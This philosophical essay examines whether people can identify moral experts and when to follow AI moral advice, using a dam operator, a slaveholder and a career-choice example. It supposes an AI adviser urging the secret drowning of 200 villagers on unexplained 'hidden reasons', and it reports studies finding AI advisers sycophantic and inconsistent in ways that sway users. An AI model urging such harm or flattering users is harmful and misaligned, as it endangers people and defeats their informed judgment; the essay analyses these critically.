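The philosopher Sarah McGrath argued in 2008 that there are no experts on morality. In a passage that Lackey quotes, she says that experts are easiest to identify when people have an independent and not seriously disputed way to check who is right. Morality has no such check. We can test a forecast of rain by looking out of the window the next day, but if an adviser says that eating meat is wrong, no later event will settle the matter for everyone.

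Michael Cholbi calls a closely related difficulty the *credentials problem*. People who need moral advice don't know enough to tell whether advice about a hard case is correct. Moral experts may be able to recognise one another, but they don't need the advice. Even a perfect definition of a moral expert wouldn't solve this, because people seeking advice still couldn't tell who met it.

We can at least test an adviser on easy cases. Cholbi (2018) points out in *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory* that almost everyone knows it is normally wrong to deceive people, injure them or break promises to them. We should be wary of an adviser that denies this. But an adviser that agrees hasn't shown that it is an expert, because almost anyone would agree.

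Cholbi also argues that a moral expert must know the correct moral theory and use it to support her advice. If utilitarianism is correct, for example, she must be a utilitarian, which means roughly that she judges acts by how much they increase overall well-being. A layperson could ask an adviser which theory it relies on, but the answer would help her identify an expert only if she already knew which theory was correct.

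Moral claims that people once disputed and now almost universally accept are the nearest thing to Goldman's eclipse. Someone could train an AI system only on texts from before 1700, when slavery had many defenders, and see whether it concluded that slavery is wrong. If it did, that would be impressive, but it would show that the system could anticipate later moral opinion, which is a sign of insight only if opinion has improved rather than just changed. Most of us are sure that it has improved in this case, but we are again relying on our own moral judgment. There are also few such cases, and the training data of ordinary AI systems already includes what people now think about them.

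None of this rules out moral experts. According to a review by Phillips (2020), McGrath's later book, *Moral Knowledge*, works from the hypothesis that people can acquire moral knowledge in all the ways they acquire ordinary empirical knowledge. If she is right, someone who has cared for dying patients for years may well know more than most people about what the dying are owed, though others would still find this hard to confirm.

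Some of what a moral adviser knows is easy to confirm. Goldman distinguishes a field's *primary* questions, such as whether abortion is wrong, from its *secondary* questions, such as what arguments people have given and how others have replied. An AI system could do extremely well on secondary questions. Falk's *Should we take moral advice from AIs?* quotes the computer scientist Thilo Hagendorff, who says that large language models have "a superhuman ability to evaluate moral situations" because a person can read only so many books and a model "basically knows the Internet". Wide reading is good evidence that a system knows the arguments but much weaker evidence that it draws the right conclusion from them, since two philosophers can read everything on abortion and still disagree.

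Developers have to decide whose answers count as correct before they can measure a system's record on moral questions. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, an early program that gave advice on medical ethics. A medical ethicist trained it by saying which response she thought was right in a series of cases, such as a patient refusing treatment. The program couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed, so a perfect score would have shown only that it agreed with its trainer.

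### Splitting a recommendation into its premises

An adviser's scientific record can still support part of its moral advice. Suppose a hospital has one donor liver and two patients who need it. Ana is 30, and Ben is 60 and has waited eight months longer. An AI system with an excellent medical record recommends giving the liver to Ana. When the surgeon asks why, it gives four premises.

| Premise | Kind | Does the medical record support it? |
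|---|---|---|
| Either patient will die within weeks without a transplant | Factual | Yes |
| The liver would give Ana about 30 more years, and Ben about 12 | Factual | Yes |
| The liver should go to whoever would gain more years | Moral | No |
| Ben's longer wait doesn't outweigh this | Moral | No |

Suppose the system's record on medical questions justifies 99% confidence in each of the two factual premises, and the surgeon is 60% confident that both moral premises are right. If these are independent, she should be about 59% confident that the whole argument is sound (0.99 × 0.99 × 0.6). Even if the system never made a medical mistake, this would rise only to 60%. The recommendation might still be right for some other reason, but the system's record on medical questions doesn't show whether it is.

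New facts sometimes settle a moral disagreement. If the system found that Ben would live longer than Ana after a transplant, people who cared about years gained and people who cared about waiting time would both choose him. A system with a good record in logic could also help by showing the surgeon that two of her principles conflict, though she would still have to choose which one to give up.

She could also ask conditional questions, such as who should get the liver if only years matter, and how much weight she would have to give waiting time before the answer changed. The system's record supports its answers to these questions much better than it supports the original recommendation. This is like the violinist asking her surgeon for a probability and then using her own payoffs.

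The two kinds of premise aren't always easy to separate, though. "Further treatment would be futile" sounds like a medical finding, and doctors can check it if it means that the treatment won't keep the patient alive. But it may mean that a few more weeks unconscious aren't worth having, which doctors can't check. If the surgeon isn't sure which meaning applies to the system's claim, she can ask what observation would show that the claim was false.

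### Believing a moral claim on someone's word

If nobody can check the moral premises, the surgeon might accept them simply because they came from the system. Philosophers call this *pure moral deference*, which means believing that an act is right or wrong only because someone else says it is. Many people find it odd. Nobody minds if a woman believes there will be an eclipse on Tuesday because an astronomer told her so, even if she has no idea why it will happen. But something seems to be missing if her only reason for thinking that eating meat is wrong is that a friend told her so.

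Alison Hills argued in 2009 that a woman who takes her friend's word that eating meat is wrong lacks moral understanding. Someone who understands why eating meat is wrong (if it is) can explain it in her own words and work out what follows for similar cases, such as wearing leather. She can also give up meat for the reasons that make it wrong. Hills accepts that the woman might *know* from her friend's word that eating meat is wrong, but thinks that people have strong reasons to want understanding as well.

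Hills's argument still applies if the adviser really is superior, since knowing the correct verdict isn't the same as understanding why it is correct. The argument suggests using such an adviser as a teacher, by asking for its reasons and trying to see how they support its verdict. But some of those reasons might be too complicated for any human to understand. People then couldn't come to understand them by thinking for themselves either, so the value of understanding would be a weaker reason not to defer.

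David Enoch replied in 2014 that moral mistakes often hurt other people. He considers someone who tends to support wars when they start and regret it later, and whose friend has better judgment about wars. If she insists on relying on her own judgment for the sake of her understanding, she exposes other people to a greater risk of being wronged. Enoch thinks this is self-indulgent and that she should defer to her friend.

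Enoch's argument gets stronger as the adviser gets better, but it depends on knowing that the adviser is better. Suppose a minister makes the wrong moral choice in 20% of her decisions, and an adviser would do so in only 5%. Deferring would then prevent 15 wrong choices in every 100. But if there is a one-in-three chance that the adviser's moral judgment is no better than a coin toss, her expected error rate when she defers is also 20% (2/3 × 5% + 1/3 × 50%). If the chance is any higher, she would do better to decide for herself. The credentials problem is therefore a much more serious objection to Enoch than to Hills.

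In Enoch's example, the woman knows that her friend has better judgment because she has come to regret her own decisions. This suggests that moral judgment can be roughly checked against what people think of a decision later, when they have seen the results and are less caught up in it. McGrath's argument leaves out this check. A person could use it to assess an adviser's record on everyday moral questions. It would fail if the adviser also influenced how she looked back on her decisions, and AI systems that are better than people at persuasion might well do that.

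Paulina Sliwa defends moral advice on different grounds. In a 2012 passage that Lackey quotes, she says that a biased person's further thinking may be biased too, which is the point behind Lackey's example of the sexist remarks. A manager deciding whether to promote a friend would be wise to ask somebody else. The adviser needn't be wiser than he is about morality in general, only less biased about this case. He can partly test the adviser for bias by swapping the candidates' names and seeing whether the advice changes. A vastly superior adviser might help him more, but he could get much of the benefit from any sensible person who didn't know either candidate.

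*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* gives another explanation of why moral deference seems odd: it resembles deferring to a peer, someone no more likely to be right than we are. On this view, deferring to a real moral superior would not be odd. But we would first need some reason to think that the adviser is one.

### How people rate moral advice from AI

Researchers have tried to assess AI systems' moral advice by asking people to rate it. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher who writes the *New York Times* advice column "The Ethicist". They had 900 people rate advice on 50 dilemmas. According to The Decoder, people rated the model's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced.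 In a companion study, people slightly preferred an earlier GPT model's moral explanations to those of ordinary people. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that such findings should be taken with "a grain of salt" because the column's questions are so difficult.

Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, point out that some of those columns may have been in GPT-4o's training data. Their own study tested GPT-4 on 20 dilemmas that the newspaper published after the model's release. They showed the model one of Appiah's replies so that it would write in a similar style. The raters were 100 people recruited online, 69 business students, and 17 clergy and academics with expertise in ethics. None of them knew who had written which answer. When they had to choose the more useful answer, they picked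 the model's 57% of the time. The ethics experts picked it 55.5% of the time, but with only 17 of them, this could easily be chance.

Meincke and his co-authors then ran an experiment with 642 other people. One group saw only the dilemmas and chose an AI system over a human expert as their adviser 27.4% of the time. A second group saw both answers with their sources and found the model's more useful 46.8% of the time. A third group saw the answers without their sources and preferred the model's 53.7% of the time. The first group chose whom to ask, while the other two judged which answer was more useful, so the higher figures may not mean that people warm to AI advice once they have read it. The second and third groups answered the same question about the same texts, which makes the 7-point difference between them more informative.

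These ratings don't show that the advice was right. The researchers had no answer key, so the raters could only go by their own moral views and the quality of the writing. Slave owners in 1750 would probably have given higher ratings to an adviser who approved of slavery. An adviser that understood morality better than its raters could be rated lower whenever it disagreed with them. Using ethics experts as raters helps less than it seems to, because we would first have to identify the moral experts.

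There is also evidence that people reward things other than correctness, such as style. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) had 299 American adults rate moral judgments by GPT-4 and by university students without knowing the source. The adults rated GPT-4's more highly. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes this to GPT-4's writing style. Meincke and his co-authors acknowledge that they couldn't separate the substance of the advice from the writing either.

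Agreement may also affect how people judge an adviser. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), people discussed a donation decision with either an AI system or another person. They rated the AI advisers as more rational, trustworthy and convincing. The AI advisers were also more sycophantic, and the more sycophantic an adviser of either kind was, the less manipulative people rated it. People donated about the same amount whether they had talked to an AI system, a person or nobody.

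Moral advice can influence people even when the adviser has no settled view. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023) describes an experiment in which researchers asked ChatGPT whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. It argued for or against the sacrifice depending on how they worded the question. They showed one of these answers to each of 1,851 Americans and analysed the responses of the 767 who correctly remembered both the advice and its source. Their judgments tended to move towards the advice they had read. A follow-up, *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), reports the same effect even when the advice came with no argument, so people weren't simply responding to good reasons.

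Comparing an AI system with average human opinion doesn't establish which moral judgments are correct either. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a study in which two OpenAI models predicted how people would rate 60 actions, from immoral to good. The predictions followed the same general pattern as the ratings of 940 people, but differed clearly from them for 52 of the actions. The models tended to predict higher ratings for good actions, and lower ratings for bad ones, than people gave. The study shows that the models were poor at predicting what people think, but it doesn't show whether the people's ratings were correct.

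People seem more comfortable with AI when there is something to check against. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) reports that people accept AI more readily for checking whether others follow moral rules than for making moral decisions. This seems sensible, because somebody has already chosen the rules. But 35% of people asked about checking rules mentioned AI's lack of ulterior motives, compared with 18% of those asked about making decisions, and we have seen that we can't take good motives for granted.

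### Whether a machine can have moral authority

The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2021 that people shouldn't follow a machine's moral advice at all. Nikolaj Møller, an ethicist, summarises the argument in Media Evolution's *On AI Moral Advisors for Sustainability* (2022), roughly as follows:

1. We should follow moral advice only from someone with moral authority.
2. To have moral authority, an adviser must show wisdom, compassion and trustworthiness, and be able to stand behind what she says.
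3. We need facial expressions, body language and tone of voice to tell whether an adviser has these qualities.
4. Machines have none of these, so they can't have moral authority.

Møller rejects each of the first three steps. Against the second, he says that we can learn from a friend we trust that someone is a moral authority, without seeing her wisdom or compassion for ourselves. Against the third, he points out that readers often judge an author to be wise or compassionate from a book alone. Some AI systems now have expressive voices, but nobody should think a system wiser because it sounds kind. This also seems to count against Sparrow.

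Møller replies to the first step with the example of Henry, a devout Christian who has excellent moral judgment but is so shy that he advises only his family. Henry has no moral authority in his community, but anyone who learned from his family how good his judgment is would have reason to follow his advice. Møller concludes that we should look for good judgment, whether or not it comes with authority.

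This seems right, but it raises the credentials problem again. Henry's relatives can recognise his good judgment because they share his Christian values and can compare his advice with them. They would find it much harder to judge an adviser whose moral views went far beyond theirs. Møller suggests looking for relevant moral experience and for freedom from distorting influences such as racial bias. We can test an AI system for some kinds of bias, but it is less clear what would count as moral experience for a system that has only read about things like broken promises.

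Sparrow's point about standing behind one's words is harder to dismiss. A doctor who advises a family to turn off a ventilator has to face them afterwards, and she could lose her licence if she was careless. This gives her a reason to be careful and the family some evidence that she means what she says. An AI system may have nothing similar to lose, though the company that sells it might. Its advice could still be correct, but the family would have one less reason to believe it. Møller notes that people remain responsible for what they do even if they do it because an AI system told them to.

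## Recommendations to do something abhorrent

Imagine that an AI system has advised the operator of a dam for ten years. Its advice was right whenever anyone could check it. On a few moral questions, the operator disagreed with it at first and later came to agree. One night it tells her to open a relief gate at once and warn nobody. The water would fill a side valley and drown the 200 people who live there. The system gives no reason, except that she would agree if she could understand everything it knows.

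This is an *abhorrent recommendation*, meaning advice to do something that the person advised regards as gravely wrong. The argument for following it is short:

1. The adviser is almost always right about what people should do.
2. It recommends drowning the villagers.
3. So the operator should probably drown them.

Few people would open the gate, but it takes some work to say what is wrong with the argument.

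It would be hard to establish that the adviser is almost always right about what people should do, because there is no agreed way to check moral answers. But suppose that 999,000 of every million recommendations are right, that killing innocent people is the right thing to do in one of those million cases, and that one in a hundred of the adviser's 1,000 mistakes is a recommendation to kill innocent people. It would then recommend such killings 11 times and be right once. If only one mistake in 100,000 were a recommendation to kill innocent people, then by Bayes' rule the adviser would be right about 99% of the time when it recommended a killing. The operator can't tell which of these error rates is closer to the truth, because the adviser has never recommended a killing before.

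She may also doubt that the system really made this recommendation. Someone could have tampered with the system, or this could be a badly designed drill. And even if drowning the villagers is probably right, she may need to be more certain than that before doing it.

She could also conclude that the adviser is less reliable than she thought, like Zagzebski's patient, who trusts his own view of the 4,000 pills more than he trusts the doctor. The system might answer that it can judge better than she can how sure she should be. Philosophers have argued about this kind of disagreement for centuries, mostly in cases where the adviser is a god.

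### If a god commanded it

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, a man who is prosecuting his own father tells Socrates that the pious is whatever all the gods love. Socrates asks whether the gods love it because it is pious, or it is pious because they love it. *Is Morality Given?* (2008), a dialogue by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, includes a version of this question: Does God *know* what is moral, so that God's orders are good advice? If so, morality is separate from God.

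For an ordinary adviser, this seems to be the only plausible option. If drowning the villagers is right, some fact about the world makes it right, and the adviser has noticed that fact. The operator can therefore ask what the fact is, and the adviser could be mistaken about it.

Divine command theorists hold that acts are obligatory because God commands them. In *What if God commanded something terrible?*, Morriston (2009) asks what would follow if God ordered people to sacrifice randomly chosen ten-year-olds every year in a long and painful ritual. The theory seems to imply that they would be obligated to do it.

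One reply is that a good God couldn't give such an order. Morriston considers this the theory's best hope, but it requires an account of what makes God good. If "good" only means "does whatever God commands", a good God could command anything. If compassion and justice make God good, they would make anyone else good too, and God would have to meet a standard that God didn't set. The claim that a good adviser would never recommend an atrocity has the same problem. It reassures only someone who can say what makes an adviser good and can tell whether this one is.

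The philosopher Robert Adams replied by changing the theory so that only the commands of a loving God create obligations. A God who ordered the sacrifices wouldn't be loving, so it wouldn't be wrong to disobey. But Adams has to accept that it wouldn't be wrong to obey either, because on his theory nothing is wrong unless it goes against a loving God's commands. Morriston rejects this because he thinks causing intense and prolonged suffering counts against an act in every possible situation, whatever God is like.

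### Kant and Kierkegaard on Abraham

Adams also distinguishes what would be right if God commanded something terrible from what we should think if we were *told* that God had commanded it. The operator faces the second question, since she has only a message.

In the Book of Genesis, God tells Abraham to sacrifice his son Isaac, and an angel stops him at the last moment. Immanuel Kant thought Abraham should have refused, because he could never be certain that the voice was God's. In a passage that Morriston quotes, Kant suggests that Abraham should have told the voice, "That I ought not to kill my good son is quite certain."

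Kant, in *Religion within the Limits of Bare Reason* (1793), makes the same point about an inquisitor who condemns a man to death for his beliefs. The inquisitor thinks God ordered it, but the order reached him through documents that people wrote and interpreted, and any of them could have made a mistake. Kant concludes that the risk of doing something extremely wrong is enough to condemn the inquisitor. Mahboobi-Arani, in *Kant's Critical Analysis of the Story of Abraham*, traces the argument to Kant's view that human knowledge is too limited for anyone to be certain that a revelation comes from God.

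Unlike Abraham, the dam operator can check where her message came from, because an engineer can confirm that the system sent it. But that wouldn't show that the system works properly and means well, and the message itself is some evidence that it doesn't. Following Kant, she can still say that she is more certain that the drowning is wrong than that the message is the sound judgment of a well-meaning adviser.

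Kant may overstate what people can be certain of, though. Morriston accepts that moral intuition is fallible, but he thinks the belief that causing suffering counts against an act is about as unlikely to be wrong as the belief that nothing can be red and green all over. His claim is about what counts against an act, not whether the act is wrong overall. If the dam were about to burst above a city, the deaths in the side valley would still count against opening the gate, but opening it might not be wrong.

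*Fear and Trembling* (1843), by the Danish philosopher Søren Kierkegaard, presents Abraham differently. Its fictional author, Johannes de Silentio, contrasts him with tragic heroes such as Agamemnon, who sacrifices his daughter so that the Greek fleet can sail. The other Greeks can understand Agamemnon's terrible act, but Abraham can't explain himself to anyone. According to *The Father of Faith*, Silentio places Abraham above the ethical sphere entirely, as someone who responds to God in faith. Abraham's obedience also isn't based on a calculation that things will probably turn out well. Adams (1990) points out that the book explicitly distinguishes "the absurd", which Abraham believes in, from the merely improbable or unforeseen.

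Adams sides with Kant, but Quinn (2002) argues in *Obligation, divine commands and Abraham's dilemma* that Adams hasn't shown that Kant's solution is better than Kierkegaard's, on which it isn't wrong for Abraham to kill his son. Quinn may be right about the theological question, but Kierkegaard's solution doesn't help someone who has to assess advice. Silentio doesn't want a disturbed man to obey a voice that tells him to kill his son, and the operator can't tell whether she is in Abraham's position or the disturbed man's.

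### Reasons beyond our grasp

The system told the operator that she would agree if she understood everything it knows. Rissler (2002) defends a similar claim about God. He argues that a command could seem abhorrently evil to us and really be good, because God's goodness goes beyond what we can understand. As Morriston describes his view, a person should obey even a command to torture children if two conditions hold:

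- he has tried to doubt that the command comes from God and finds that he can't;
- he can conceive that God has *some* good purpose, even if he can't conceive what it is.

Rissler makes an exception for commands that would overturn all of a person's moral judgments, such as an order to do evil and avoid good from now on. He also thinks everyone else should try to stop the person who obeys, because they haven't received the command and should conclude that the person is mistaken or lying.

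Morriston responds with a character called Abe, who can't stop believing that God wants him to torture children. Abe asks his pastor and everyone at his church, and they all tell him to see a psychiatrist. They agree with him that God is good and sometimes has reasons that people can't understand, and they know how certain he feels. So Abe has no evidence that they lack. He has very strong evidence that a good God wouldn't want this, and his only counterargument is that God *might* have a reason.

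This seems right about Abe, but the operator has more to go on than a feeling. She has the system's record, which is often why we trust unexplained advice. Suppose a harbour pilot, with no time to explain, tells a ship's captain to steer away from what looks like clear, deep water. The pilot has given many such instructions before, and the charts later showed why they were right. The captain has good reason to believe that there is something under the water. An adviser's unexplained reasons can justify belief if people have found that its earlier unexplained advice of the same kind was good. The system has no such record for recommendations to kill people.

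Appealing to hidden reasons to defend the system's advice also weakens the operator's grounds for trusting that advice. Morriston asks how we can be sure that God wouldn't lie or break promises if we can't be sure that he wouldn't command torture. Likewise, if the system might have reasons beyond the operator's grasp for drowning a village, it might also have such reasons for telling her that this is right when it isn't. Skeptical theists face a similar problem.

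Morriston adds that the terrible commands in the Bible often come with reasons that anyone can understand. God tells King Saul to kill all the Amalekites, including the babies, because their ancestors had attacked the Israelites some 400 years earlier, and we can see that this is a bad reason.

### How sure one must be to act

Even if the operator comes to believe the system is probably right, her decision about whether to open the gate still depends on what is at stake.

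Let *p* be the probability that the advice is right, *G* the gain from following it if it is right, and *L* the loss from following it if it is wrong, both compared with not following it. Following the advice is better on average if *pG* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, which is the same as

*p* > *L*/(*L* + *G*)

If the gain and the loss are equal, she needs more than 50% confidence. If the loss is ten times the gain, she needs about 91%. If the loss is 1,000 times the gain, she needs 1,000/1,001, or slightly more than 99.9%. Even an adviser that was right about 99.9% of recommendations of exactly this kind would fall just short.

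A person can therefore believe that advice is right and still reasonably refuse to follow it. Someone who is 99% sure that a gun isn't loaded believes that it isn't loaded, but she shouldn't point it at a friend and pull the trigger for fun.

The operator also can't be more confident in the advice than she is that everything behind it is in order. If she thinks, after hearing the advice, that there is a one in 500 chance someone has tampered with the system, its advice alone can't make her much more than 99.8% sure. A longer record of right answers before tonight wouldn't raise that limit.

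Kant sets the bar even higher. He thinks people must be *certain* that what they are about to do isn't wrong, and he rejects *probabilism*, the view that it is enough if the act may well be right. In the formula, this is like making *L* infinitely large. Kant's rule is about moral wrongness, not bad luck, so it is less paralysing than it sounds. A surgeon can be certain that operating is permissible without being certain that the patient will survive. But the rule doesn't help when every option might be wrong. If the dam may be about to burst, the operator can't be certain that leaving the gate shut is permissible either.

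The formula can also set the threshold too low. Suppose the system now claims that the dam will burst and kill 20,000 people in the main valley unless she opens the gate. Opening it saves 19,800 lives on balance if the system is right, and kills 200 people for nothing if it is wrong. Counting only lives, the threshold is 200/20,000, so she should open the gate if she is more than 1% confident. Most people would find this shocking, perhaps because they think killing someone is worse than letting someone die. If she counts each death she causes as ten, the threshold rises to 10%. People who think it is always wrong to kill the innocent wouldn't use the formula here at all.

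The formula is even less useful if the system won't explain its recommendation, because then she doesn't know *G*. A claim of an enormous gain doesn't necessarily give her a stronger reason, as the earlier discussion of Pascal showed.

Irreversible acts need more caution than the threshold requires, because the threshold compares acting now with never acting. Suppose *L* is 1,000, *G* is 1, and she is 99.95% confident, which is above the threshold. If she acts now, she gains about 0.5 on average (0.9995 × 1 − 0.0005 × 1,000). If waiting a week would settle whether the advice is right but reduce the gain by a tenth, she gains about 0.9 on average by waiting (0.9995 × 0.9). She should therefore wait, even though the advice passes the test. Waiting would help less if she could undo the act, because she could correct a mistake later.

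But refusing can be irreversible too. If the dam bursts tonight, she won't get another chance to save the city. The system may be insisting that she act at once because the emergency is real, but somebody who wanted to keep her from checking would also insist on it.

### If morality itself seemed horrible

So far the operator has refused because the advice might be wrong. In *The Moral Void* (2008), Yudkowsky asks whether people should do something horrible even if it is right. He imagines that morality is written on a stone tablet somewhere in the structure of the universe, and that someone reads it and finds the words "Pain Is Good". He asks what his readers would have *wanted* the tablet to say, and suggests doing that instead.

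He worries that people's morality can be switched off. In 1966 the Israeli psychologist Georges Tamarin told 1,066 schoolchildren the biblical story of Joshua, whose army killed everyone in Jericho, and asked whether Joshua had acted rightly. Another 168 children heard the same story about a "General Lin" in ancient China.

| | Approved | Partly disapproved | Totally disapproved |
|---|---|---|---|
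| Joshua | 66% | 8% | 26% |
| General Lin | 7% | 18% | 75% |

Yudkowsky concludes that the word "God" can stop people from using their moral judgment, and thinks the word "morality" could do the same. The experiment doesn't fully support this, since the children may have seen Joshua as a hero of their own people. But it suggests that a respected name can make a massacre seem acceptable, which is a reason to worry about advisers with excellent reputations.

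His suggestion that we follow our own wishes is harder to accept. One reader commented that he couldn't just write his own tablet, because a psychopath could do that too. A slaveholder who read that slavery was wrong could also ask himself what he wished the tablet said.

Yudkowsky's later post *Could Anything Be Right?* contains a better objection to the tablet. He asks whether there could be a morality that no human could see, want, or find any argument for, and what would make it morality rather than writing on a stone. In *Superintelligence 24*, part of an online discussion of Bostrom's book, KatjaGrace (2015) asked whether an objective morality would be relevant if we didn't care about it. One reader answered that something nobody cared about couldn't be morality.

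Bentham's Bulldog (2026), by contrast, argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that if our wishes conflict with what is objectively valuable, we should follow what is valuable. Suppose you are about to drink something that you don't know is poisoned. You have a reason not to drink it, because you would refuse it if you knew. On this view, moral facts give us reasons in the same way, because they describe roughly what we would care about if we knew more and thought better.

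The poison example works because the drinker already wants to stay alive, and the new information shows her how. If the tablet says that pain is good, nothing she cares about gives her a reason to agree. Long reflection might persuade her, but it might also corrupt her judgment. Bentham's Bulldog recognises that reflection could lead people astray, and would let AI systems make the big decisions only after strong evidence that they aren't scheming and are good at philosophy. Even then, the post suggests a compromise in which people keep control of the solar system and AI systems decide what happens in the rest of the universe.

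Its strongest argument, which Bostrom also gives, is that past societies made grave moral mistakes and ours probably does too. If we are wrong about something important, good advice about it may well seem horrible or ridiculous to us.

### Advice to a slaveholder

A way of judging advice that always led people to refuse would protect the villagers but also leave slavery in place. So we should test it on a second case, where the advice is right but the person receiving it finds it absurd.

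Suppose a planter in Virginia in 1750 has an adviser that has always been right about crops, prices and illness. It tells him to free the 40 people he holds as slaves. Everyone he respects owns slaves, he would lose most of his fortune, and he thinks the idea is mad. A good criterion should lead the dam operator to refuse and the planter to agree. The table shows how well four possible criteria meet this test.

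| Criterion | Drown the villagers? | Free the slaves? |
|---|---|---|
| Gut reaction | No | No |
| Fixed prohibitions | No | Depends on the list |
| Agreement after reflection | Probably not | Perhaps |
| Intelligible justification | Not without good reasons | Yes |

The operator is horrified and the planter is scornful, so both refuse. Their feelings are equally strong, and neither can tell from a gut reaction alone whether the recommendation is immoral or just unfamiliar. Tamarin's experiment also suggests that an adviser's prestige could change the operator's reaction.

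**Fixed prohibitions.** A rule against killing innocent people stops the operator and leaves the planter free to agree. But we chose that rule already knowing which of them should refuse. The planter might instead have a rule against breaking the law, which would often stop him from freeing anyone, because from 1723 to 1782 Virginia largely prohibited owners from freeing slaves without official permission. A short list of rules against the worst acts is still useful, because people who keep to it will refuse to do those things however persuasive the adviser is. They will also refuse in the rare case where breaking a rule is right. And a good list would allow the planter to free people but give him no reason to do it.

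**Agreement after reflection.** Here each of them takes time, hears the arguments and talks to other people before deciding. Adams (2002) says in *Responses* that competence in ethics includes forming one's own moral beliefs and being able to disagree with others for good reasons. Reflection gives people a chance to use that ability. The operator would probably still refuse, unless a very persuasive adviser wore her down. The planter might agree, but his fortune gives him a motive to find objections. Even people who agree might not act on it. Thomas Jefferson wrote that slavery was wrong but freed only a handful of the hundreds of people he enslaved.

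Asking the people most affected would help. The 40 people on the plantation would almost certainly want to be free, and the 200 villagers would object to being drowned. The difference between the two cases would be much clearer if each decision-maker had to justify the act to those people.

The **intelligible justification** criterion requires an adviser to give reasons that the person advised and other people can understand and examine. "You would agree if you knew what I know" doesn't qualify, so the operator refuses. The planter's adviser can say that the people the planter owns feel pain, love their children and want to run their own lives, and that the planter would think it monstrous if someone enslaved him. The planter can confirm all of this without leaving his plantation. Quakers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, had already appealed to the golden rule in a 1688 protest against slavery.

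The planter might object that the people he owns aren't ready for freedom. Kant answered that nobody can become ready for freedom without first being free. He accepted that rulers might have to postpone emancipation, but he thought it unjust to refuse it on principle. The planter can understand this argument even if he doesn't like it.

Reasons help the operator too. If the system says the dam is about to burst, she can read the pressure gauges and wake an engineer. She can also ask why she shouldn't phone the village first. If there is time for people to climb the hill, she may be able to save the city without killing anyone. If there isn't, she faces a terrible choice between 200 lives and 20,000, but people can discuss it, and she no longer has to take the adviser's word for it.

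This criterion does best on the two cases, but it has drawbacks. Some good advice may depend on reasons that no human could follow, and people who insist on understanding will sometimes refuse it. Many people have also found bad reasons intelligible, including the reason for killing the Amalekites. So an intelligible justification seems necessary before anyone does something abhorrent, but it isn't sufficient. Demanding one for everything would be foolish, since the captain was right to listen to the pilot.

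The threshold explains part of this difference. If the adviser is wrong, the planter loses money that he might earn back. If it is right, 40 people and their descendants gain their freedom. If that gain is 100 times the loss, he should free them even if he is only 1% confident that the advice is right (the threshold is 1/101). But he would get a very different number if he counted only his own losses. His main mistake is thinking that the people he enslaves don't matter, and he has to correct it before the calculation can help him.

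### What an extreme case can show

The case of the dam can refute a general rule even though it is far-fetched. Anyone who claims that we should *always* follow an adviser with a good enough record has to say that the operator should open the gate. If she shouldn't, the rule is false. We can also change one detail of the case at a time, such as adding a reason for the advice or giving the villagers a warning, and see whether the answer changes.

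Such stories are less useful when they include facts that nobody could know. If we stipulate that the adviser is infallible about morality, it follows that drowning the villagers, as it recommends, is right. But the operator's good reasons for refusing were that the system might be mistaken, dishonest or broken, and the stipulation removes all of them. Someone who still says she should refuse may not have set those doubts aside. Or they may think that no adviser could be right about this, and so reject the stipulation.

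Philosophers of religion have a similar problem with a perfectly good God who commands an atrocity. If such a God couldn't do that, then "if a perfectly good God commanded an atrocity, it would be obligatory" is a *counterpossible*, a conditional whose first half is impossible. On a common theory, all counterpossibles are trivially true. Morriston disagrees, because "if God were evil, God would be good" seems plainly false. *Morriston's Important New Paper on Divine Command Theory*, a blog post by exapologist (2015), reproduces the abstract of his reply to Richard Davis and Paul Franks, who think he handles these conditionals badly. *What if God commanded something horrible?* (Kremers) defends divine command theory by appeal to pragmatics, the study of how people interpret sentences in context. If experts can't agree on what such sentences mean, we should be careful about drawing practical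 lessons from our reactions to them.

A judgment about whether to follow an infallible adviser may not apply to a very reliable one. If following right advice gains 1 and following wrong advice loses 1,000, someone should follow an adviser that is certainly right but refuse one that is right 99.9% of the time. So a reader who would open the gate for an infallible adviser hasn't agreed to open it for one that could exist.

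If a dam operator refuses to drown a village when a system recommends it, we can't conclude much about how she should treat ordinary advice. If the system had only ever advised her on when to service the turbines, a mistake would waste an afternoon of her work, and she could reasonably follow its advice without asking why.

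## What makes advice helpful to the person advised

When a system advises the dam operator on servicing the turbines, it is easy to tell whether the advice is helpful, because she only wants the turbines to keep running. Advice about a person's own life is harder to judge. "Helpful" could then mean any of four things:

- the advice answers the question she asked;
- it serves the aims she has now;
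- it serves her good, even if she doesn't realise it;
- she approves of it afterwards.

### One recommendation, four standards

Priya is a junior doctor who wants to be a surgeon. She asks an AI system which surgical training post has the highest completion rate, and it tells her to apply for one in Aberdeen.

That post has the highest rate, so the advice answers her question. But Priya also wants to see her sick father every weekend, and he lives in Exeter, at the other end of Britain. She didn't mention him because she was only asking about completion rates. A surgical post in Exeter would serve her present aims better. The gene case has the same gap between what someone asks and what they want.

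Suppose that Priya would be a competent but lonely surgeon, and much happier as a family doctor, who gets to know the same patients over many years. Then neither surgical post would be good for her. Yet if she took the advice to go to Aberdeen, she might well approve of it ten years later. By then her friends would be surgeons, she would be proud of her work, and she might feel sorry for family doctors. If she became a family doctor instead, she would probably be glad that she had avoided surgery.

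| Recommendation | Answers her question | Serves her present aims | Serves her good | Wins her approval later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery in Aberdeen | Yes | No | No | Probably |
| Surgery in Exeter | No | Yes | No | Probably |
| Family medicine in Exeter | No | Partly | Yes | Probably |

The system could have found out about her father by asking whether anything else mattered to her, but asking wouldn't have revealed that surgery would be bad for her, because she doesn't know that herself. To make sense of the claim that surgery would be bad for her, we need some account of what is good for a person.

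### What a better-informed self would want

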